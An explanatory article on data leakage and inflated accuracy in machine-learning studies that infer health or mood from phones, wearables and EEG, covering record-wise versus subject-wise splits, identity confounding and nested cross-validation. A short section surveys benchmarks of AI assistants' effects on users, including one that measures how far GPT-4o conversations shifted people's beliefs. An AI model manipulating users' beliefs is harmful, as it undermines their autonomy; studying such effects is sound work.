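# Data leakage and inflated results when benchmarking AI effects on human users

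## What data leakage is and why studies of people are prone to it

Data leakage occurs when a predictive model receives information during training, tuning or testing that it would not have in real use, which raises its test score. A model that seems to detect depression from phone data nine times in ten may do little better than guessing on new patients. Leakage occurs across the sciences, and researchers have documented it many times in studies that infer people's health, mood or emotions from phones, wearable sensors and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

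Those studies matter to the newer question of how AI assistants affect their users, such as whether a chatbot leaves people calmer, lonelier, better informed or more dependent. Some attempts to answer it use the same kind of model on the same kind of data, while others use quite different methods and make different errors.

### Training, testing and guessing

These models learn from labelled examples. If a phone records someone's movement, for instance, software cuts the signal into short windows and turns each window into a list of numbers, called features, such as the average acceleration. Each list is a record, and each person, called a subject, usually supplies hundreds of them. Every record has a label, such as "depressed" or "not depressed". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until it maps the features to the right labels. The researchers then run the model on test data,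 which are records they kept out of training, and count how often it is right. A model can memorise its training examples, so only the test score measures how well it does on new ones.

Setting aside test data from a small dataset leaves little for training, so most researchers in this area use cross-validation instead. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (Wilimitis and Walsh, 2023) describes the usual form. Researchers divide the data into parts, often five or ten, train the model on all but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The combined score estimates how the model would do on data from outside the study.

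That estimate is reliable only if the data are split appropriately. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the relationship between the training and test data should match the one between the whole study's data and the model's future users. If the model has to diagnose new people, the split must be subject-wise, with all of each person's records in either training or test. If it has to follow one patient over time, it can be trained on that patient's earlier records and tested on later ones. A record-wise split matches neither use because it assigns records at random, so the same person appears in both training and test.

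How to split the data depends on whether the model, once in use, will already have labelled data from the person it is making a prediction about. The terms "diagnosis" and "prognosis" are a poor guide, and the literature gives conflicting advice for each. Saeb and colleagues prescribe subject-wise splits for diagnosis and splits by time for prognosis, whereas Wilimitis and Walsh suggest record-wise splits for diagnosis at a clinical visit and subject-wise splits for prognosis.

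A test score also has to be compared with the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing without information. This is 50% with two equally common labels and 25% with four. If 80% of the records share one label, a model that always gives that label scores 80%, so plain accuracy is misleading when the labels are unbalanced. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, point out that the theoretical chance levels hold exactly only for infinite data. When they used standard algorithms to sort random noise into two classes, accuracy on small samples reached 70% or more. By their calculation, a two-class result is significant at the 5% level only if accuracy exceeds 70% with 20 samples, 62.5% with 40, 58% with 100 and 53.6% with 500.

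Those thresholds are calculated as if each sample were an independent coin toss. A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. Researchers repeatedly shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure to see how it scores when there is no real relationship to find. If the real score beats all of 99 shuffled runs, the result is significant at the 1% level.

### How information gets across

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship does not exist in the population the claim is about, so the score usually overstates what the model can do. The paper focuses on science that uses a model's performance as the evidence for a claim. Engineers can release a product on a small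 scale to find out whether it works, but published findings are seldom tested that way.

They gathered 22 papers from 17 fields that reported errors of this sort. Together, the 22 papers identified 294 others that were affected, and leakage was among the problems in every field. The same two researchers keep a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The additions include affective computing (the inference of emotion by computer). These counts don't show how common the errors are, because nobody drew the papers at random. The researchers treat their original figure as a lower bound because most of the reviews behind it checked only the text of papers, not the code.

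Kapoor and Narayanan also checked the text and code of 12 papers on predicting civil war, and re-analysed the data where they found errors. Four papers contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed modern machine learning beats logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three and shrank to almost nothing in the fourth. Twelve papers is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if leakage produces high scores and high scores become headline findings.

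Their taxonomy has eight types. For data from people, four routes matter most.

Leakage can occur when someone's records are in both the training and test sets. A model can then identify the person and reuse their label from training without detecting any condition, which is known as identity confounding. Timing can also cause leakage (temporal leakage), because records made minutes apart resemble each other whatever the subject was feeling, and a model can then infer the label from timing alone.

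Information can also leak through the label or the stimulus (the film, image or sound that researchers present to a subject). Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In emotion research, the film often determines the label, so a model can score well by recognising the film, which is a case of label contamination.

The remaining kind of leakage occurs when researchers choose features, settings or the best of several models after looking at test results. It can severely inflate results, even though it sounds the most innocent. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured its effect using brain scans of several hundred young people. They predicted each person's age, score on a reasoning test and attention problems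 from maps of how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. Without leakage, the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems was 0.01, which is close to zero. When they chose the features using all the data, including the test portion, and changed nothing else, the correlation rose to 0.48.

A brain map contains thousands of connections, and in any one sample some of them will correlate with attention scores by chance. Selecting connections using the whole sample favors the chance correlations that also hold in the test portion. Wilimitis and Walsh explain that doing all selecting, scaling and tuning inside the training portion of each round prevents this.

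The same error raised scores less for the other two targets, adding 0.17 for the reasoning score and only 0.03 for age, which the scans already predicted well. Duplicating a fifth of the subjects had a similar effect, adding 0.28 for attention problems and 0.04 for age. Leakage inflated scores most where the scans predicted the target least well, and small samples made its effects worse. One error, adjusting for background variables across the combined data, lowered scores instead. Mood and wellbeing probably leave faint traces in sensor data, so leakage in studies of them is likely to have an effect closer to that for attention problems than for age.

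Autism research shows that the problem persists. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, published in October 2026, notes that studies combining brain scans with questionnaires report accuracies of 95% to 100%. In a blind challenge, where entrants never saw the test data, the best entries scored about 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their score fell to 0.72 at a hospital site added afterwards. The scales and inputs differed, so the results can't be subtracted directly, but the gap is hard to attribute to better models.

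### Few people, many records

The typical dataset has few subjects and many records, because recruiting people is expensive, while a sensor can keep recording the same person at little extra cost. One dataset that Saeb and colleagues analysed has 10,299 records from 30 people, or about 343 per person. Each record covers 2.56 seconds of movement.

The dataset's ten thousand records contain less information than ten thousand independent observations would, because each person's records share a gait, a body and a way of carrying the phone. After 342 records from one person, another adds little. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, uses the term pseudoreplication for treating such related measurements as independent. In a single issue of the journal *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of the papers did this, and Lazic suspected that another 36% did too. Moen,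 Fricano-Kugler and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Clustered Data*, give an example of how this can understate uncertainty. When they estimated the effect of a treatment on mouse neurons, the standard error (the uncertainty around the estimate) rose from 1.90 to 5.04 once the analysis took account of which mouse each neuron came from.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size: the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones in hand. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, give the formula for groups of equal size. With k people and m records from each, the total is divided by a correction called the design effect:

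design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = (m × k) / design effect

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between records from the same person, which is the share of the total variation in a measurement that lies between people rather than within them. At ρ = 0, the records are independent and the effective sample size is the total number of records. At ρ = 1, each person's records are identical, the design effect equals m, and the effective sample size is the number of people.

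Killip and colleagues work through a trial with 4 doctors and 32 patients each. With ρ at just 0.017 the design effect is 1.527, and 128 patients count as 84. Values of 0.01 to 0.02 are usual for patients who merely share a doctor. Successive snatches of one person's walk must be far more alike than that. Applied to 30 people with 343 records each, and with values of ρ chosen for illustration, the formula gives:

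| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,299 |
| 0.017 | 6.8 | 1,511 |
| 0.1 | 35.2 | 293 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 60 |
| 1 | 343 | 30 |

Longer recording does not help much. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 thirty people can never provide more information than sixty independent observations, even if they wear the sensor for a year. Only adding more people raises that limit. The formula applies best to things that differ between people, such as a diagnosis. When each subject goes through every condition, such as sitting and then walking, comparisons within a person can be more precise than the table suggests.

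This also changes how to read the chance thresholds. Suppose a model gets 56% right on 500 test records, above the 53.6% that Combrisson and Jerbi require. If the records came from 20 people, 25 each, and the model's hits and misses correlate within a person at 0.5, the 500 records carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. The threshold then rises to about 62.5%, which the model's 56% doesn't reach.

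Leakage and a small effective sample are separate problems, though both arise from the same kind of data. Leakage inflates the score, while a small effective sample makes it uncertain in both directions. A subject-wise split removes identity confounding, but the score from a study of thirty people is still uncertain.

### Three ways to measure what an assistant does to people

How much of this carries over to AI assistants depends on what the researchers measure.

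Some studies infer the user's state from signals or text. DeepLearning.AI's *measuring models manipulation* describes one example, the Puppet benchmark by Jocelyn Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. People talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and various language models then estimated how far the conversation had shifted each person's beliefs. The same approach could use heart rate or EEG in place of text. Because these studies compare a model's predictions with true answers, leakage can occur in any of the ways described above.

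Another approach is to score the assistant's behaviour in test conversations, with no person present. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which the assistant talks with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person. A judge model then decides whether the conversation shows a given helpful or harmful behaviour. The result describes what the assistant did, but does not measure whether anyone would be better or worse off for it. The ImpactBench team accept that such behaviours must ultimately be tied to validated human outcomes.

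The most direct way to study how AI affects users is to measure outcomes in people. *DeliberationBench* ran a randomized experiment in which 4,088 US participants discussed policy proposals with six language models, and recorded how the participants' opinions changed. Such experiments are slow and expensive, but testing the assistant alone is a poor substitute. *ChatBench* compares language models working alone with people using them on the same 396 questions, and shows that the accuracy of a model working alone does not predict the accuracy of its users.

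Leakage in the strict sense occurs only when a predictive model has access to information about the answer that it should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan also apply the term to any test set that does not represent the population of interest, and by that definition almost every artificial benchmark has leakage. The drawback of this wider usage is that it gives the same name to problems that need different fixes.

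In scored conversations, the main worries are judge error, simulated users who do not behave like real ones (such as a simulated teenager who writes like a language model), and weak construct validity, meaning that a score does not measure what it is supposed to measure. True leakage can still occur if developers tune a judge model on the same expert ratings they later use to validate it. Trials with people risk pseudoreplication when one participant contributes many conversations, and spillover when members of the comparison group use a chatbot on their own. A subject-wise split fixes none of these problems.

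## Activity recognition from smartphones: the same people in training and test data

Saeb and colleagues explain what goes wrong with a record-wise split by imagining a study of four people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model has to identify who has the disease from walking speed alone.

With a subject-wise split, about the best the model can do is treat slow walking as a sign of Parkinson's. That rule classifies the fastest and slowest of the four people correctly but gets the slow healthy walker and the fast patient wrong, so accuracy is roughly 50%, no better than guessing. Now suppose the researchers time each person ten times and split the 40 records at random. When a test record comes from the slow healthy walker, the training data already contain others at exactly 0.4 metres per second, all labelled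 healthy, and no patient walks at that speed. The model therefore classifies this record correctly, and everyone else's in the same way. Accuracy is 100%, although walking speed is no better a guide to Parkinson's than before.

This is the simplest form of identity confounding. If a fifth person walked at 0.5 metres per second, halfway between a healthy person's speed and a patient's, the model would have no basis for a prediction.

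### Thirty people and six activities

Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect in the 30-person phone dataset discussed above. Its subjects sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs, and each record has 561 features. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 50 decision trees, each built from a different portion of the data. They varied the number of people and the number of parts in the cross-validation, and repeated every combination 100 times with new random draws.

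With record-wise splits, the error was about 2% with only two people and stayed there as the number of people grew. With subject-wise splits, the error was 27% when the model trained on one person and was tested on another. The subject-wise error fell to 9% with 30 people, and to about 7% when the model trained on 29 of the 30 at a time.

The flat record-wise result is suspicious in itself, because a model that is learning to recognize walking in general should improve as it trains on more people. This model could do well without more people because its training data already included examples of the test subject's own walking.

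The leaked information was each person's own way of doing each activity. Everyone performed all six activities, so the model could not tell whether someone was sitting or climbing stairs just by recognising who was carrying the phone. The 2% figure is therefore misleading mainly as a claim about people who were not in the training data. Leakage is more dangerous in diagnosis, where each person usually has one label throughout the study, because recognising the person is then enough to get every record right.

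Saeb and colleagues studied that case with simulated patients. They generated each value from this formula:

y(s,r,n) = a × β(s) + b × u(s,n) + c × v(s,r,n) + d × ε(n)

Here y(s,r,n) is the value of feature n in record r from subject s. The four terms are:

- **a × β(s)**, the effect of the disease. β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. With a set to 0.5, the two groups differ by 1 on average.
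- **b × u(s,n)**, the differences between people. The program draws u at random once for each person and feature, so it is identical in all of that person's records.
- **c × v(s,r,n)**, the variation within a person, which the program draws afresh for every record.
- **d × ε(n)**, a random component belonging to the feature itself and common to the whole population. With d at 0.1 it is small.

Each simulated person had 100 records of ten features, and half the people were ill. The team varied b and c from 0 to 2 and the number of people from 4 to 32.

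The second term identifies each person, like a fingerprint. At b = 2, the difference between two people with the same diagnosis has a standard deviation of about 2.8 on any one feature, nearly three times the gap that the disease creates. These differences hide the disease when a model is tested on new people, but they are the most useful information in the data when the model was trained on records from the test subjects. So when there were few people, raising b made the subject-wise error much worse and left the record-wise error almost unchanged.

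Because the data were artificial, the researchers could also check which estimate was right by generating data for ten more people and running the trained models on them. The subject-wise error was close to the true error, and the record-wise error was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, since people in a larger group are harder to tell apart, but it was still present with 32 people.

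Record-wise splits were common in published work. Saeb and colleagues searched for papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, screened the first 200 of 369 results, and found 62 that qualified. Of these, 28 split the data by record and 34 by subject. Among the 47 papers that gave usable figures, the median reported error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13.0% for subject-wise ones. The papers covered different conditions and sensors, so this difference can't be attributed to the type of split alone. Despite their flawed splits, the record-wise papers were cited about as often as the subject-wise ones, with medians of 9.0 and 10.5 citations.

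### The case against subject-wise splits

A gap between two error estimates does not show which one is wrong. Max Little, one of the paper's reviewers, thought the subject-wise estimate could be wrong. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) includes his criticism, Gaël Varoquaux's comments as a second reviewer, and a reply from Saeb's team.

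Little starts from the theory of cross-validation, which assumes that training and test records are independent of each other and come from the same distribution. Suppose that each record is produced by picking a person at random and then drawing a value from that person's own distribution. The records will cluster by person but still be independent of each other. A random split of these records satisfies both assumptions, but a split by person breaks the second, because the test subject's distribution is missing from the training data. The model may then underfit, missing part of the pattern that links features to labels because the researchers removed that part from the training data. On this account, the subject-wise error is too high, and the record-wise error may be about right.

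He backs this up by showing that real data can look like his model. For one feature in a dataset of Parkinson's voice recordings, every subject's values differed significantly in distribution from everyone else's, while successive recordings from the same person were barely correlated (0.06 on average).

Little's argument is valid, but it concerns the error on further recordings from people already in the study. His model assumes that the next record comes from one of those people, so a random split estimates that error correctly. A clinic wants to know the error on its next patient, whose data will follow a distribution that was not in the training data. The mismatch Little describes as a defect of the test will therefore also occur when the model is used. Saeb's team make much the same point in their reply, noting that in a small enough group, a record-wise split would let a model diagnose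 Parkinson's from the length of people's noses.

Models trained on a handful of people surely underfit, and that could explain some of the gap between the two splits, but comparing error rates isn't enough to determine how much.

### Shuffling diagnoses between people

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, found a way to measure identity confounding directly. Their method is a permutation test with one change, which is that the labels move between people and not between records:

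1. Assign the records at random to a training half and a test half, as in an ordinary record-wise split.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, so that all of one person's records receive the same new label.
3. Train the model on the training half, using the shuffled labels.
4. Score its predictions for the test half against the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (they did so 1,000 times).

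The shuffle removes any systematic link between the features and the disease, but each person still has the same label in the training and test halves. A model can therefore beat chance only by recognising people, and the margin by which it does so measures identity confounding. If the model scores no higher with the real diagnoses than with the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that it has detected the disease.

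An ordinary permutation test would miss this. Shuffling labels record by record also breaks the link between person and label, so the shuffled scores fall to chance level. The score of a model that only recognises people would then appear highly significant.

The team applied their test to three Parkinson's datasets and scored the models by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen record from a patient above a randomly chosen record from a healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In all three datasets, the shuffled scores were well above 0.5.

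The most striking result came from mPower, a study in which people recorded their voices and tapped on their phone screens at home. The researchers selected 11 men with Parkinson's and 11 without, matched by age, each with at least 100 voice recordings. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports an AUC of 0.952 with the real diagnoses, which many readers would take as a sign of an excellent diagnostic tool. But the median AUC with shuffled diagnoses was about the same, at 0.954.

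In tapping data from 22 men, identity confounding was again strong, but the real score was better than nearly all the shuffled ones (p = 0.014), so the model had also learned something about the disease. With a subject-wise split the evidence was weaker (p = 0.055). The results may differ between tasks because voice recordings carry more personal detail. They reflect the speaker's pitch, the background noise at home and the distance between mouth and microphone, which vary between people but stay much the same for any one person.

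Little gave independence between records as a reason to trust the random split. The earlier paper also tested Little's model by simulating 20 people whose records were independent and who differed only in their averages, with no disease effect. A record-wise split still produced an AUC of 0.89.

He was partly right about underfitting. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues enlarged the tapping sample from 22 people to 48 and then 290, subject-wise models became much better at detecting the disease, which suggests that the small sample had caused them to underfit. The remedy is to recruit more people. But underfitting cannot explain why a model scores 0.95 on diagnoses the researchers assigned at random.

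Identity confounding and a real signal can also occur together. In one of their simulations with a strong disease effect, the AUC was 0.97 with a record-wise split and 0.95 with a subject-wise split, even though the model was also recognising people. In an otherwise identical simulation with no disease effect, the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.57. As in the brain-scan study by Rosenblatt and colleagues, leakage inflated the results more when the real signal was weak or absent.

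Other kinds of data identify people just as easily. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* used the same shuffle, and its record-wise classifiers identified participants from movement data with perfect accuracy. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, a model trained only to tell people apart by their EEG recovered their depression diagnoses perfectly.

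The method cannot be used on the activity data above because it requires each person to have a single label, and someone who both sits and walks has several. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that restricted kinds of shuffling might work for such data, but they leave this for later research.

### Overlapping windows, voices and hops

Later studies repeated the comparison on other tasks and help explain which choices make the inflation worse. One is cutting a continuous signal into overlapping windows, so that each record shares part of its signal with the one before. Many researchers do this because it yields more training examples. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) tested the practice on 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. The window moved forward 0.2 seconds at a time, so each 5-second window shared 4.8 seconds of signal with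 the next. Splitting these records at random puts near-copies in both the training and test sets.

The study reported F1 scores, which as calculated there equal the share of windows labelled correctly. Record-wise splits raised the scores of the two best models by about 10 points on average when windows did not overlap, and by 16 points when they did. Under subject-wise testing, overlap brought almost no benefit, although it made the dataset almost nine times larger and training correspondingly slower.

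A team relying on the leaky test would have chosen the wrong window length as well as reporting the wrong score. With overlapping windows and a record-wise split, those two models appeared to improve as the windows got longer, because longer windows share more of their signal. Under subject-wise testing this trend vanished, and windows longer than about a second brought no important gain.

Only flexible models scored higher because of the leak. One such model, nearest neighbours, labels a new record according to the most similar training records. Its best score fell from 0.96 to 0.89 when Dehghani and colleagues split the data by subject. A model that stores only one average per activity scored about the same either way, since it doesn't retain details about individuals.

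The same pattern appears in a study of knee surgery patients by Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*. They recorded 623 sideways hops by 72 people who had had a torn ligament reconstructed, and tried to predict from each hop whether the person was afraid of another injury. The label came from one item in a questionnaire, and half of the participants were in each group. These are the accuracies for five of the ten models:

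| Model | Record-wise split | Each person held out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Extra trees (a relative of the random forest) | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The flexible models appear to beat logistic regression by 15 to 21 points with the record-wise split, but by at most five when whole people are held out. Accuracy varied so much from person to person that each average in the right-hand column is uncertain by about four points, so there may be no real difference between the models. Kapoor and Narayanan saw a similar advantage disappear in the civil war papers.

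Even the figures in the right-hand column could be too high. Before any cross-validation, Karbalaie and colleagues ranked the features by how well they predicted fear and kept the best ten. They argue that this was harmless because the ten stayed fixed throughout. But the ranking appears to have used the labels of people who later served as test subjects, which would be the same feature-selection error that Rosenblatt and colleagues demonstrated. This would not affect the comparison between splits much, since both used the same features, but 0.69 may overstate the performance a clinic would get.

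A very large group may not solve the problem, even though it is harder to pick out one person among thousands. In *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques*, Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi (2021) took two mPower voice recordings from each of nearly 2,500 people, half of them with Parkinson's, and set aside a third of the people for a final test. One of their models, a support vector machine, scored about 73.5% in record-wise cross-validation and 62% to 63% in subject-wise, so one other recording of the same voice was enough to raise the score by about 11 points.

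Accuracy on the final test, which used unseen people, was lower than both estimates. For this model, the record-wise estimate was about 20 points too high and the subject-wise estimate about 10 points too high, which implies a true accuracy only slightly above 50%. For a random forest, the record-wise estimate was more than 25 points too high and the subject-wise estimate about 3 points too high. Subject-wise estimates can therefore also be too high, possibly because of the tuning, though the paper does not establish the cause.

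Tougui and colleagues then drew the final test set by record instead, and its score agreed with the record-wise cross-validation score to within about two points. Both scores came from people whose recordings were also in the training data, so a paper reporting this agreement would seem to confirm its result on held-out data even though the model had not been tested on new people.

### What a subject-wise split leaves in place

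Little's other objection has held up better. He says the underlying problem is that the model relies on a confound, and that changing the split deals with only one of the possible confounds. In his example, all the healthy subjects in a study are younger than the patients, so a model could pass a subject-wise test by detecting age.

In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network with 86.4 million parameters on voice data from 106 people with Parkinson's and 147 without, keeping each person's recordings on one side of the split. The network's AUC was 0.843. However, the patients were on average 27.5 years older than the healthy subjects, and a simple model given only people's ages scored 0.875.

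When the researchers looked only at people aged 60 to 80, the age model dropped to 0.568, close to chance, while the network still scored 0.787. Some of the network's score may have come from another confound, because every Canadian in the study was a patient. The network scored 0.726 on Americans of that age alone, which the researchers consider their least confounded estimate. The voice seems to carry a sign of the disease, but a much weaker one than the headline score suggests.

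A record-wise split would not have helped, because it would have let the network exploit identity as well as age. Shukla and colleagues recommend a second check: giving a simple model only age and sex and testing it on the same splits. None of the 13 published studies of Parkinson's and the voice that they examined had done this, and only seven reported the ages of both groups.

Varoquaux agrees with Saeb's team that a diagnostic model must be tested on new people, but he warns against testing on one case at a time. This method, called leave-one-out testing, is common in medical research because it keeps almost all the data for training. But a single case gives a very poor measure of error, and running many rounds does not make up for it. He recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data, redrawn many times. Little adds that leaving out one person at a time produces highly variable results,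 because people differ so much.

The hop study partly supports this. With one person held out at a time, the standard deviation of accuracy across people was around 30 percentage points, but the averages hardly changed when a third of the participants were held out at once. In that dataset, leave-one-out gave a fair overall figure, but the result of any single round could be misleading.

Saeb's team also concede that even if the algorithm wasn't trained on the test subjects, its developers have seen their data and may keep adjusting the model until it does well on them. This is hard to avoid in a small study. They suggest withholding data from a separate group of people from the beginning, or repeating the study with new subjects and a preregistered plan.

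### When to split by person and when by time

A subject-wise split is right for diagnosis almost by definition, because a clinic that has labelled records from a patient already knows the diagnosis and doesn't need the model. The same applies to anything that stays fixed for a person over the period of interest, such as a personality trait or a long-standing condition.

When the outcome is a state that changes over time, such as a patient's symptoms, a model can legitimately learn from a person's past to predict that person's future. Varoquaux distinguishes this case from prediction for new people by writing the outcome as y = f(X, Z) + e, where X is the sensor data, Z is a variable such as which person the record came from, and e is noise. If the model is meant for new people, researchers need its average error over all possible values of Z, so they must hold out whole people. If it will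 be used on someone whose earlier records it was trained on, Z is given, and that person's records belong in both training and test data.

Even when a patient's records belong in both the training and test data, they should not be split at random. Saeb et al. point out that a random split lets a model use knowledge of the future. For example, the model could judge how a patient was doing in March using labelled records from April, which nobody would have had in March. Splitting the records by time prevents this.

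The right test for activity recognition depends on the product. A fitness watch that works without calibration has no labelled data from its owner, so its error is best estimated by a subject-wise figure, like the 7% in the 30-person study. If the owner first calibrates the watch by performing each exercise once, it will probably do better than that, and Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that subject-wise testing would underestimate such a system's performance. The 2% record-wise figure is not the right estimate for a calibrated watch either, because a random split can put records made seconds apart in both the training and test data. A fair test would calibrate the watch in one session and measure its errors in another, preferably on a different day.

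A personal model also needs a tougher comparison than chance. If someone's mood is usually about the same, predicting their average every day will be right much of the time, and a model that tracks mood has to beat that. For a product that starts with data from other people and adapts to each owner, developers need to test the model both on people who are new to it, which covers the first day of use, and on later data from people it has adapted to.

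## Diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy from EEG

Diagnostic studies usually have one EEG recording of several minutes per person. A hundred recordings are too few to train a neural network, so researchers cut each recording into segments a few seconds long and treat every segment as a separate record. Five minutes yields 150 two-second segments, and 98 people yield nearly 15,000. With a record-wise split, each person in the test data will also have more than a hundred segments in the training data.

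A model can easily match those segments to the person they came from. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, attribute these individual EEG patterns to differences in brain anatomy, skull thickness, resting rhythms and how people approach a mental task. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, plotted segments from three datasets so that similar ones lay close together. Each person's segments formed a tight cluster, but patients and healthy people did not separate clearly.

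### Two published networks, tested on new people

In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire and colleagues (2024) tested two convolutional neural networks from earlier papers with both kinds of split, leaving the networks' designs unchanged. Convolutional networks learn to detect short patterns anywhere in a signal or image.

The first network's task was to identify Alzheimer's disease in recordings from 98 patients at a memory clinic in California. Half had dementia due to Alzheimer's, and the other half complained of memory problems but showed no impairment when tested. Each record was two seconds of signal from 19 electrodes, taken while the patient rested with open eyes.

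The network labelled 99.8% of the test segments correctly with a record-wise split, but 53.0% with a subject-wise split. The 95% confidence interval for the subject-wise result, 43.1% to 64.8%, included the chance level of 50%. The Alzheimer's patients were ten years older on average, which, if anything, should have made the task easier.

The second network classified EEG segments as seizure or non-seizure. Its data covered 47 seizures in 14 patients, plus an equal amount of seizure-free recording from each patient. The researchers converted each 1.5-second segment into an image showing the strength of each frequency over time. Accuracy was 79.1% with a record-wise split and 65.1% with a subject-wise split.

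The drop was smaller because, as in the phone activity data, each person had more than one label. The network could still learn what seizures look like in a particular patient, or even recognise a particular seizure. The seizures lasted about a minute on average, or some 40 segments each, and a random split divides these between the training and test data.

Brookshire and colleagues doubt that training a detector on each patient's own past seizures would be practical, because someone would first have to label a large set of recordings from every patient.

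They also checked how 63 published studies had tested networks that identify neurological or psychiatric conditions from EEG. Only 17 (27%) clearly kept each person's segments together. Another 39 used record-wise splits, three used both kinds in different analyses, and four were unclear. The search was not exhaustive. They counted a paper as record-wise if it described dividing recordings into segments but did not mention keeping each person's segments together, so some of the 39 may have kept them together without reporting it. Others deliberately trained a separate model for each patient, which is not necessarily an error.

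Eight of the ten authors worked for SPARK Neuro, which develops diagnostic aids for brain disease and paid for the study. University groups have since found the same effect.

### Recognising 88 people from one second of signal

Brookshire and colleagues inferred from the drop in accuracy that their first network had recognised individual people. *How to Evaluate Your Medical Time Series Classification?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly. The researchers used a public dataset of 88 people, of whom 36 had Alzheimer's, 23 had frontotemporal dementia (a different disease with overlapping symptoms) and 29 were healthy. They cut the recordings into nearly 70,000 one-second segments and trained four networks to tell the three groups apart.

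They then trained the same networks on two other tasks. One was to name the person a segment came from. The other was to predict fictitious diagnoses, which the team had assigned to people at random, much as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did with Parkinson's data. These are the accuracies of the simplest network and the best one:

| Task | Split | Simplest network | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
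| Real diagnosis | Record-wise | 58.7% | 97.7% |
| Real diagnosis | Subject-wise | 49.1% | 52.4% |
| Fictitious diagnosis | Record-wise | 46.3% | 97.1% |
| Naming the person | Record-wise | 30.9% | 98.8% |

The paper reports inflation of up to 50%. The best network's accuracy was inflated by 45 percentage points, and its F1 score, which gives the three groups equal weight, by 49. The simplest network was much worse at recognising people, and its accuracy was inflated by only about 10 points.

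Wang and colleagues conclude that the best network learned almost nothing about dementia under a record-wise split, which may be too strong. Its scores on real and fictitious diagnoses were both near the ceiling, so knowledge of the disease could hardly have raised the real score further. Its subject-wise score was also somewhat better than the roughly 41% a model would get by always answering "Alzheimer's". But if a network can score 97% on fictitious diagnoses, a similar score on real ones is no evidence that it can diagnose dementia.

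The problem persisted in a far larger dataset of heart recordings from 17,596 people. One network identified the right person for 84% of the segments. The network that did best on dementia scored 90% on real heart diagnoses with a record-wise split and 71% with a subject-wise one. It still scored 71% on fictitious diagnoses, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five labels.

### Nested cross-validation

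Even with a subject-wise split, information can leak during a neural network's training. A network goes through its training data many times, and after too many passes it starts to memorise the data. Researchers therefore track its error on data from other people, called the validation set, and keep the version with the lowest error. Many EEG studies use the test set as the validation set. They are then choosing a model by its test results, so the score is too high even though the network never trained on those people.

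Nested cross-validation prevents this by keeping three groups of people apart. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, used this procedure:

1. Divide the people into ten groups and set one aside as the test group.
2. Divide everyone else into ten new groups and set one of those aside for validation.
3. Train the network on the other nine, checking its error on the validation group after each pass.
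4. Stop once that error has gone 15 passes without improving, and return to the best version.
5. Score this version on the test group.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until each of the ten inner groups has served for validation, which gives ten scores for the same test group.
7. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the original ten groups as the test group.

This takes 100 training runs. In the most thorough version, each test or validation group is a single person, so a dataset of 88 people needs 88 × 87 = 7,656 runs for each network design.

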